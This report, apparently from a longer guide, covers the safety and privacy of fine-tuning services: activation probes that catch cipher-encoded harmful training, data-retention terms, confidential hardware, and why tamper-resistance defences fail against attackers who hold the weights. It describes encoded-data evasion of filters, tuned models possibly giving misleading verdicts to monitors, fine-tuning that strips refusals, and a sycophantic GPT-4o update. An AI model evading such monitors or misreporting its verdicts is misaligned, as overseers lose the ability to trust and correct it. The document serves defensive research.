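If the operator hosts the tuned model, it can check each request and answer. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced CIFR, a benchmark for detecting when a customer has trained a model to handle harmful requests in an encoded form that filters don't recognise. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B separately on harmless datasets and on encoded harmful ones, then compared several ways of monitoring the resulting models.

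Their own method uses a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations instead of its text. It takes the activations h at the last token of the request, in the model's 32nd layer, and calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

The numbers w and b come from training the probe on labelled examples, and σ turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the value at which to block a request or send it for review. The calculation adds very little computing because the model already produces h when it processes the request.

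| Monitor | Average detected over seven encodings | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| The tuned model, asked to judge the request | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| A separate Claude model from 2024 | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Below 0.1% | 0% |

The tuned model did better than the separate one, presumably because it had learned the encodings. But an operator can't rely on the tuned model's verdicts, since the customer's data could also have taught it to give misleading ones. The probe was trained on four of the seven encodings and detected every harmful request in those. In the three it wasn't trained on, it detected between 96.8 and 99.5 per cent of harmful requests. It also worked across differently tuned versions of the same base model, so an operator wouldn't need a new probe for every customer.

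These results are strong, but the tests were limited. All the encoded requests were harmful, so a probe that flagged anything encoded would have scored just as well. The tested probe did handle protein sequences correctly, so it wasn't flagging all unusual text. The researchers didn't test whether customers who know about the probe could train the model to evade it, and the benchmark covers only one base model and a limited range of encodings and harms.

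A probe trained only on plain text had limited success with new encodings, but adding one family of encodings to its training data improved it greatly. An operator would have to keep adding new encodings. The researchers found at least 100 independent patterns in the activations that could each separate harmful from harmless requests. They warn that a probe, which uses only one combination of the activations, could miss harmful requests that show up in other combinations.

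Monitoring occasionally blocks requests from honest customers. On one set of ordinary questions and answers, the probe was wrong 0.4 per cent of the time. If all those errors were false alarms, a business sending 10,000 requests a day would have about 40 blocked. That would be a nuisance for a support chatbot and could be serious for a hospital. The operator also has to process the content of every request, and its contract with the customer may limit who can read it.

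### Withdrawal and downloads

OpenAI can withdraw a tuned model by no longer accepting the identifier that the customer uses to call it. It would also have to find related models, because it saves a usable checkpoint after each of the last three passes through the training data and lets customers start new jobs from a model they have already tuned. This power also makes honest customers dependent on the operator. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. However, customers can't move their tuned models to another company.

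A service that allows downloads gives the customer that freedom but loses most of its control. The table compares OpenAI's arrangement with one like Tinker's.

| Point in the job | Operator keeps the weights | Customer writes the loop and can download |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the data | The whole file, before training starts | Batches, as they arrive |
| Changing the training | The operator decides | Possible in part, but the customer sets most of the terms |
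| Testing the model | Before the customer can use it | Only if the operator holds back the download for a test |
| Monitoring use | Every request | Only requests that still go through the operator |
| Withdrawing the model | Stops all use | Leaves downloaded copies working |

Probes can't protect a downloaded model, because the new host would have to run them and anyone planning misuse could leave them out. An auditing agent could still work, since the operator has the base model, the adapter and the training batches it has received. But the audit would have to finish before the first download. Because customers save checkpoints throughout a run, the operator might have to audit many versions of a model that costs a few dollars to train.

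### Are the checks worth having?

One argument against these checks is that someone whom OpenAI turns away can fine-tune an open-weight model at home without any checks, and loses little by doing so if the closed models on offer are mostly older or smaller ones. The checks also burden honest customers. One complained on OpenAI's forum of paying to prepare a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later". A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes fine-tuning features as fundamentally at odds with the safeguards in closed models. On that view, a closed model shouldn't be considered low-risk merely because it refuses harmful requests before fine-tuning.

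Supporters can answer that imperfect checks still catch many harmful jobs, especially in combination. If an audit misses 44 per cent of harmful jobs and monitoring then misses a tenth of those, about 4 per cent escape both. The real share would probably be higher, because data disguised well enough to get past an audit may also get past monitoring. Even so, evading several checks takes more skill and time than uploading a harmful dataset openly. Tests of the finished model also help customers who have damaged its refusals by accident, since they have no reason to evade the tests.

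Checks on a closed model are more useful the further the model is ahead of open-weight alternatives, because customers can't get the same ability elsewhere. They would matter far more for a company's newest flagship than for GPT-4.1. With an open-weight model that customers can download, the operator can do little to prevent deliberate misuse, but it can still test the model and give the customer the results. Automatically rejecting files that a data filter flags is the hardest check to justify on either kind of service, because it blocks legitimate projects such as Ayala's classifier and misses disguised data. Having a person or an auditing agent review flagged files would cost more but turn away fewer honest customers.

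## What does a customer reveal by using a hosted service?

A customer who fine-tunes on a hosted service gives the operator readable copies of the training examples and relies mostly on a contract to limit what happens to them. The main services promise not to train other models on that data unless the customer agrees. They differ more in how long they keep the data and whether their staff may read it. Some new hardware can hide the data from the operator during training, but hiding it would also block safety checks that depend on reading it.

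### From upload to deletion

When the support company uploads its 5,000 messages to OpenAI, the file stays there until the company deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the company has set. OpenAI also keeps a record of the fine-tuning job until the company deletes it, and abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain customer content, for up to 30 days. It can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people. Even if the company deletes its file the day after training, some of the content could remain in the logs for another four weeks.

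OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, under which it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Training files and fine-tuning jobs aren't eligible. A hospital could have this arrangement for its everyday questions while thousands of discharge letters it used for fine-tuning remain on OpenAI's machines because nobody deleted the training file.

With Microsoft and Amazon, the training file sits in the customer's own cloud account. Microsoft encrypts the file, lets the customer add its own encryption key and doesn't show the data to OpenAI or other model developers. Amazon's Bedrock reads the file from the customer's storage using a permission that the customer grants, as AWS's *Model customization access and security* explains. Both arrangements give the customer more control over the original file. Encryption protects a stored file from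 someone who steals the disk, but the training program can still read it.

Tinker receives the messages in batches, so there may be no single file to delete. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, the company keeps customer content only as long as it needs to provide the service or comply with the law. A departing customer normally has 30 days to download its content and weights, unless the company ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. After that the company may delete the rest, and it must delete personal data if the customer asks in writing. The terms also authorise four subcontractors to process personal data, including OpenAI for its moderation filter. OpenAI could therefore receive some of the support company's messages, though the terms don't specify which content the filter checks.

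Deleting the training data does not delete the tuned model, and attackers can recover some of the data from that model. A customer that wants the data gone therefore also has to delete the adapter and every saved checkpoint. OpenAI saves up to three checkpoints per job. On Tinker, the number depends on how many the customer's program saved, and any downloaded copies have to be deleted too.

### What the contracts allow

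| | Training other models on the data | How long the data stays | Access by staff | Rights to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only if the customer opts in | Until the customer deletes it; logs for up to 30 days | Possible under standard settings | Only the customer can use it; OpenAI holds the weights |
| Microsoft | Only with the customer's permission | Until the customer deletes it | Flagged prompts and answers | Only the customer can use it, and can delete it |
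| AWS | No | The original stays in the customer's storage | None to prompts and answers | Only the customer can use it; AWS holds the weights |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No | As long as the service or the law requires | Allowed for any content, to check compliance | The customer can download weights for open models |

The first column is the most reassuring. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* limits the use of fine-tuning data to the customer's own job, and OpenAI uses such data to improve its models only if the customer chooses to share it. Microsoft's and Amazon's promises about staff access cover only prompts and answers, not training files. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes abuse detection as fully automated. Microsoft's reviewers can open flagged exchanges only one request at a time, from secured workstations and with a manager's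 approval.

Thinking Machines Lab, which runs Tinker, promises never to train on customer content, but its terms may still allow training on anonymised personal data. The main contract bars the company from using customer content to improve its technology. However, the attached data agreement, which takes priority on personal data, lets the company anonymise that data and process the result "for its own purposes". Nothing suggests that the company trains on it, but a cautious customer should ask it to rule out such training in writing.

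The standard terms also forbid customers to upload health or financial information. That excludes a hospital's discharge letters and perhaps some of the support company's messages about double charges. Larger customers can negotiate an agreement that overrides the standard one, and the provider advertises extra access controls to security-sensitive industries. Under the standard terms, a customer that spent $3.30 on a job could usually claim no more than $100 if its data leaked, unless the provider had been grossly negligent or broken the law.

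### Inspection against confidentiality

Thinking Machines Lab reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customer content, by software or by hand. This lets the company investigate a suspicious account without promising to check everyone. Customers therefore have to assume that an employee might read their messages, but the clause gives outsiders little assurance that anyone is checking for misuse.

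Clearer wording wouldn't remove the conflict between privacy and auditing. An operator that can't read the data can't use an auditing agent like the one from Egler and colleagues, and the secrecy benefits dishonest customers as much as honest ones.

AI companies have already had this dispute over ordinary use of their best models. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then softened the rule by planning a program in which companies with zero-retention policies would store the data themselves or with certain cloud providers.

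OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across several exchanges, so checking each one separately can miss it. OpenAI addresses this with a system called Private Safety Processing. According to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of the technical guide, the system encrypts any exchange that a filter flags or a sampling rule selects, and stores it for 30 days in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks then look for patterns across related exchanges. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to show them the text in an appeal.

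This is a promising compromise, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how much misuse the scheme catches. OpenAI's data rules also exclude training files and fine-tuning jobs from the scheme, although a single training file can change how a model answers every later request.

### Many customers on one model

An operator can save a great deal of memory by running many customers' adapters on one copy of the base model. If x is the input to a layer, the machine computes this for customer i:

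xW + (xBᵢ)Aᵢ

All customers share W, and each has its own Bᵢ and Aᵢ. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, W takes about 34 MB and a rank-16 adapter about 0.26 MB. Serving 100 customers with a shared W takes 60 MB, compared with 3.4 GB for 100 full copies. Training jobs can also share W, because LoRA never changes it.

Sharing W reveals nothing about any customer, since none of their data affects it. The risk is that the service mixes up what customers don't share, so it has to attach the right adapter to each request and update each adapter using only its owner's examples. If it used another customer's examples by mistake, the adapter's weights could retain their data, and deleting a log wouldn't remove it.

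A hosted service also needs to keep each customer's temporary data separate from other customers'. OpenAI keeps encrypted intermediate results from some prompts on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours, even for customers with zero retention, so that repeated prompts run faster. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits showed that on some graphics chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, one program could read data that another had left in the chip's local memory. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. They did this on a single machine, so it wasn't a leak between customers of a fine-tuning service, and Nvidia's chips weren't affected.

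Some of the isolation that companies advertise addresses risks other than exposure to other customers. AWS copies each model developer's model and training software into accounts that the developer can't enter. That stops Anthropic from seeing a bank's data when the bank tunes Claude on Bedrock, but it doesn't separate the bank from AWS's other customers. Project permissions in Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service, control which of an organisation's own employees can open its data.

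### What protected hardware can prove

Confidential computing aims to keep data secret even from the company that owns the machine. It uses a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Google already uses such hardware for data from phones. For fine-tuning, it would work like this:

1. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the training program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
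2. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to.
3. If both match, the customer sends the key that decrypts the training file, and the program trains on the data in protected memory.

The signature shows that the agreed program is running on genuine hardware, but not that the program is free of bugs or that the finished model won't repeat a customer's phone number.

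Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that only the newest GPUs, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support this protection. The A100 and RTX 4090 have none, and the H100 and H200 have to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially. Protected CPUs are common in ordinary servers, but in the paper's language-model tests, training entirely on one took 8 to 9.2 times as long as training on standard GPUs.

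Ge and colleagues combined a protected CPU with ordinary GPUs, aiming to prove to a regulator that a company had trained with differential privacy. A company has a motive to cheat, because the noise that protects people also makes the model less accurate. Ge and colleagues cite a finding that part of Apple's privacy system ran with differential privacy switched off.

In their design, the GPU does the gradient steps of DP-SGD, while the protected CPU adds the noise and updates the weights. The CPU also recomputes randomly chosen batches to check the GPU's work. If it checks each batch with probability p, its chance of catching at least one of M clearly falsified batches is

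1 − (1 − p)^M

If the CPU checked 5 per cent of batches, it would have a 92 per cent chance of catching a company that falsified 50 batches, but only a 23 per cent chance if the company falsified five. Even when the company is honest, rounding makes the two processors' results differ slightly, so the CPU tolerates small differences but stops the training if their running total grows too large.

The checks added only 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the time that private training took on GPUs alone, though the language models tested, GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, are tiny by current standards. Cheating on 50 updates gained less than one point on five of six tasks, so a company that only wants a better model has little reason to cheat.

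Someone who wants to expose a particular person has more reason. For a dataset of N records and T updates, the researchers estimate that M falsified updates could in the worst case multiply ε by about

√(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1))

With the support company's 5,000 records and one falsified update in 300, an ε of 1 could become about 577, which is too high to give a useful privacy guarantee. The attacks in the study caused no measurable extra leakage, but they aimed to improve the model's accuracy. The researchers say their results don't rule out attacks designed to expose data.

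The certificate could show that the operator of a hosted service kept a promise to train privately, but the operator could still read every message a customer sends for training. The operator controls the GPU, which needs readable examples to compute gradients. Hiding the messages from the operator requires protecting the GPU itself.

An operator who physically attacks a server can defeat even the newest hardware protections. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the memory connections of protected Intel and AMD processors. They extracted the keys used to sign proofs that a machine is protected, and could then make an unprotected machine appear protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud operator has. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious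 employee or a remote intruder, but less well against the cloud operator itself.

### Could the checks run inside the protected hardware?

An operator could run a safety check beside the training program, inside the same protected hardware. The check would read the training examples, and the operator would learn only whether the job had passed. Microsoft already logs only "deployable or not deployable" after testing a tuned model, although customers have to trust that it logs nothing else. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and hardware proofs could back such limits more strongly than policy alone.

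A check that returns only yes or no reveals at most one bit of information about the dataset. The customer would still need to control which checks run, because the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility in a million. An operator that could add checks freely might use them to find out whose records are in the dataset.

So far the evidence covers only parts of this idea. OpenAI's system runs automated checks on prompts, and Ge and colleagues certified private training without screening the data for harm. Egler and colleagues screened training data, but their auditor ran without that privacy protection. The large model behind the auditor would have to run inside the protected hardware too, because sending the examples to an outside service would reveal them. The auditor also missed many harmful jobs, and running it inside protected hardware wouldn't help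 it catch them.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Ayala's violence classifier failed Microsoft's check because of 70 violent lines, and the quickest way to settle such a case is for a person to read them. A private system could let the customer decide whether to show them, as OpenAI's does for prompts. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the open challenges. Every improvement to the check changes the program's hash, so customers would have to inspect the code and approve it again. Letting customers inspect the code would also let an attacker practise against the check. An independent auditor could inspect it for them, but then customers would have to trust the auditor.

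## Can safeguards survive once someone else holds the weights?

No published safeguard reliably withstands further training by someone who holds the model's weights. Some methods make harmful fine-tuning slower or more expensive, and leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked best so far. Before release, developers can also fine-tune their own model for harm to see how dangerous other people could make it, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous.

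When the support company trains a model in-house, no operator screens its messages or tests the result. The model's developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights. Casper and colleagues expect enough fine-tuning on enough data to undo this protection too, so the realistic aim is to make it so laborious to remove that few people manage it.

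### Training a model to resist

Many resistance methods rehearse the attack. During safety training, the program takes a copy of the current weights θ and updates it on harmful examples, which gives altered weights θ′. It then trains the original model on

loss = L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

L is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does ordinary tasks well, and R is a penalty for how the altered copy behaves. Some methods set R high if the altered copy has stopped refusing harmful requests. Others set it high if the copy still does ordinary tasks well, which trains the model to break when someone tampers with it.

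A developer can also make a model break by setting two gradients against each other. Suppose g is the gradient for harmful answers and c the gradient for ordinary tasks. A small training step of size η towards harmful answers changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

−η × (g · c)

If the developer has made g · c negative, this change is positive, so each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at everything else.

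These safeguards are only certain to hold while the weights stay close to the released ones, or along the short attack that the developer simulated. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 recent defences and found a version of this weakness in all of them. The developer has to choose a defence before release, without knowing how long an attacker will train. The 15 include the first stage of Antibody, which is the only part of that method that doesn't need an operator.

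The researchers tested six of the defences on four open-weight models, each under three versions of the same attack, and kept training well past the point where many evaluations stop. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were for the harmful request, rose by an average of 0.372. Under the strongest attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

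The defences didn't all fail in the same way. These are four of the results under the strongest attack, where capability is the share of ordinary test questions that the model got right:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability at release | Capability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
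| Qwen3-8B, VAA | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, VAA | 0.069 at most | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Vaccine only delayed the attacker, who ended up with a harmful model that was also more capable than the released one. VAA partly succeeded on Qwen3, leaving the attacker with a model that scored not far above guessing. It withstood the attack on Zephyr but greatly reduced the model's accuracy, which was 66.4 per cent without the defence. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one set of harmful data, and say that VAA might fail under longer training too. They also didn't tailor the attack to any defence, as a determined attacker would.

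A developer shouldn't publish a model it would otherwise withhold just because a defence survived a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and capability throughout the attack, and attacking an undefended copy in the same way for comparison. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers have found that the best methods withstand several hundred.

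### Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data

If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, an attacker can't prompt or train it to recall the method and has to teach it the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They filtered the training data by searching every document for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

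The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about dangerous biology, which were a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. The gap survived fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid a rival method. This matters to honest companies because ordinary fine-tuning could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

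The cost of computing is a weak barrier even here. At Tinker's July price for Qwen3-8B, training on 300 million tokens would cost about $130. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. Creating the stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and material for an actual weapon would probably need rarer expertise.

Two later experiments used ordinary medicine as the subject to be removed, since models small enough for repeated experiments have no dangerous skills to measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases in place of whole documents. They compared models using

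slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

In the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Filtering did little harm to knowledge of other subjects. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which addresses the worry that a model must understand a danger to recognise it.

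Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used the removed documents to train against medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, their program added one step that pushed the weights the opposite way:

θ ← θ + cη × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The plus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and c sets the strength of this effect. The researchers then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a model with about 1 billion weights back to the unfiltered model's level.

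| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attack 20 times as long, and its advantage grew with model size. The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. The attack took 2.09 million tokens, about a hundredth of one per cent of the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining, and training on that many would cost about a dollar on Tinker.

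These figures seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Part of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which depends partly on knowing how such papers are written, and a model learns that quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked for specific facts. The models and filters also differed, so we can't tell from either number how long a filtered flagship model would resist fine-tuning.

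Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage into the request, their filtered models could answer from it. Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model internally processes a dangerous subject, prevented this. No combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

Filtering is also a poor defence against harms that need no special knowledge. A model can write a fraudulent email without having read a manual on fraud, and O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data did not consistently protect against fine-tuning. In computer security, Casper and colleagues don't yet know whether a filter can remove skill at attacking systems without also removing skill at defending them. Filtering is also weaker when harmful documents are mislabelled as safe and stay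 in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes steering the unwanted knowledge into particular weights that the developer can then delete. This method can work even when many harmful documents are missed.

### Testing how harmful a model could become

The third approach leaves the model unchanged and helps the developer decide whether to release it. The developer takes a copy of the model, removes its refusals as an attacker would, trains it as well as possible for a dangerous task, and measures the result. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement fine-tuning.

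Rewarding the model for complying brought its refusal rate close to zero with no loss of general ability. Further training in biology, with access to a web browser, improved many of its scores. It still scored below o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, on three of four internal biology tests, and one point above it on the fourth. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight rival. Training for hacking barely helped, because the model's mistakes were mostly general ones, such as giving up too early or mismanaging its time.

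OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the maliciously trained model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. They also considered whether the release would give the public much more biological capability, and found that another open model performed at or near the same level on most tests.

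OpenAI also checked whether filtering gpt-oss's pretraining data had helped. It had removed some hazardous biology and roughly halved several related datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without those cuts. Halving datasets is much milder than the filtering O'Brien and colleagues did, so this is weak evidence against filtering in general, but it shows that a developer can't assume its filter worked.

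A test like this shows only what one team got out of the model. Wallace and colleagues had small datasets and simple tools, and better ones may appear after release, when the weights are already public. However, their comparison erred on the side of caution because they didn't give the rival models the same malicious training, and so probably underestimated what those models could do.

Comparing each new model only with what is already available allows small increases in capability to add up, however careful the testing. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points above the best existing one, and every developer considers 3 points acceptable. After ten releases, the public has access to a model that scores 30 points higher than the original best, and every release has passed the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also set an absolute limit.

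In mid-2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers tested their models rigorously. The practice has since spread. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes adversarial fine-tuning of both original Inkling models before release, on the grounds that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard. Outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That comparison has the flaw just described. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to the weights, because they can't learn what fine-tuning would bring out just by questioning the model.

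### What a licence can do

Developers can also forbid misuse in writing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads or uses the lab's published weights, including modified versions. It bans weapons development, malicious code, fraud and many other uses, and forbids removing the model's safeguards for these purposes. A company that builds a product on the model is responsible for its users' compliance and must tell them about known risks.

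The policy gives an address for reporting incidents but describes no monitoring and no enforcement procedure. Its restrictions on use also fit poorly with the licence listed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). That licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify and share the material without restricting how they use it. Someone who gets a modified copy from a third party might see only the licence.

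Thinking Machines Lab can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules on Tinker. If someone misuses a copy running elsewhere, the company would have to identify them and then go to court, possibly abroad. Websites that distribute models and companies that run them for a fee are better placed to act, because they can take down a modified model or refuse to serve it. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal from West Point, the US military academy, proposes legal obligations for companies that run models. None of these measures affects a model on someone's laptop. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A policy still has some use, since a hospital or bank with lawyers will usually obey it, but the bans on weapons and fraud are aimed at other users.

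### Should developers release the weights?

The best case for releasing weights starts with privacy. A hospital that trains an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to show its discharge letters to anyone or depend on a supplier that could retire the tuned model. Release also helps research. Guo and colleagues could trace refusals through Llama's layers because its weights are public, while Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get usable intermediate copies of GPT-4o. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that defenders can adapt open models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and that release spreads power beyond a few companies and countries. Some of its authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, so they have an interest in the question, though they are frank about the risks.

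The case for withholding weights is that nobody can reverse a release, while a developer that waits can still release later. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, it went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with the larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Developers also can't see how people use downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, but identifies highly motivated users as a concern. A few could be enough, according to Tse and colleagues, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

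Both sides can accept nearly all of this. They differ mainly over how much a new model adds to what people can already get, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. If a fine-tuned version is no better at dangerous tasks than existing open models, withholding the model deprives researchers and hospitals of considerable benefits and protects almost nobody. The gpt-oss tests supported release on that basis. There is much less evidence on the second question. Tse and colleagues say the outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain access, but they have no measurements of either.

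The experiments on resistance and filtering bear on a narrower disagreement about whether a developer can safely release a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. The results so far support withholding such a model, because resistance training mostly delays an attacker and the strong results for filtering come only from small models and stand-in subjects. Tse and colleagues therefore want stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before release.

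They also recommend releasing in stages. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model in ways the partners never tried.

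## What goes wrong when an organisation fine-tunes on its own machines?

An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own machines can keep its data from an outside operator, but it has to find every problem itself. The tuned model can lose some of its safety training without anyone noticing, because no outsider tests it. A downloaded base model, adapter or dataset may already contain a hidden fault. A model trained on confidential files can also repeat them to any employee who uses it, because the permissions on those files don't restrict what the model outputs.

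### Why Thomson Reuters trained its own model

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and the legal database Westlaw, wanted its own model for two reasons, according to *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026). It didn't want to depend on another company's prices and plans, and it had a large archive of legal, tax and news writing that general-purpose models weren't learning from.

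The company first tried easier options, including simple LoRA tuning, which improved the tasks it targeted but made other abilities worse. This account comes from *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. It is second-hand and gives no figures, but it agrees with a 2024 study that Kardos-Nyheim cites, in which most of what models lost was the ability to follow instructions. A model that knows more case law is of little use to a lawyer if it ignores the requested format or jurisdiction.

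The company then trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe four stages in *Thomson*, the technical report on the finished model. They changed how the model handled political and other sensitive subjects, continued its pretraining on company text, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. Full training doesn't inherently cause less forgetting than LoRA, and the earlier evidence on refusals suggests it causes more. The difference came from the precautions. The team mixed in general material, merged the weights with an earlier version after the second stage to recover lost abilities, and ran a shortened set of general tests throughout. It also skipped a separate supervised fine-tuning stage, which tended to cause rapid forgetting.

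The average legal score rose from 73.3 to 78.4 per cent and instruction-following from 85.6 to 91.4. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Chen and colleagues' results also show factuality falling from 76.2 to 73.7 and a set of robustness tests from 66.7 to 60.3, although they call coding the only area with mild forgetting.

Few organisations could copy this. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million and took roughly 30 scientists and engineers. Even then, Lorica reports, Thomson handles only 5 to 10 per cent of the model requests in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, and commercial models handle much of the rest. Smaller projects are getting easier. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) describes Google's OpenRL, which lets a company run a training service on its own cluster so that its researchers can write training loops without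 managing the GPUs. *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (LawNext, 2026) reports early talks with law firms that want to tune Thomson itself on their own data.

### Testing for lost safety training

A company can check whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety training by running the same tests before and after. Chen and colleagues did this with 11,167 test cases, fixed in advance so that every model got the same prompts. Of these, 3,867 were basic requests and 7,300 were variants of them, made for instance by encoding the text or wrapping it in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. They used another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to grade the answers.

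The table gives the percentage of cases each version passed when answering without a reasoning step, for five of the seven categories. Snowdon is the version after the first stage, which changed the model's values.

| Category | Cases | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable information | 2,700 | 92.2 | 69.4 | 86.4 |
| Resisting jailbreaks and planted instructions | 1,077 | 95.0 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
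| Privacy and confidentiality | 1,100 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 97.9 |
| Harmful content and misuse | 4,190 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 87.5 |
| Answering safe requests | 450 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| All seven categories | 11,167 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 90.2 |

The first stage of training more than tripled the number of failures, from about 720 to 2,365. Later training removed most of the added failures, but the finished model still failed about 1,100 cases, about 50% more than the model Thomson Reuters had downloaded.

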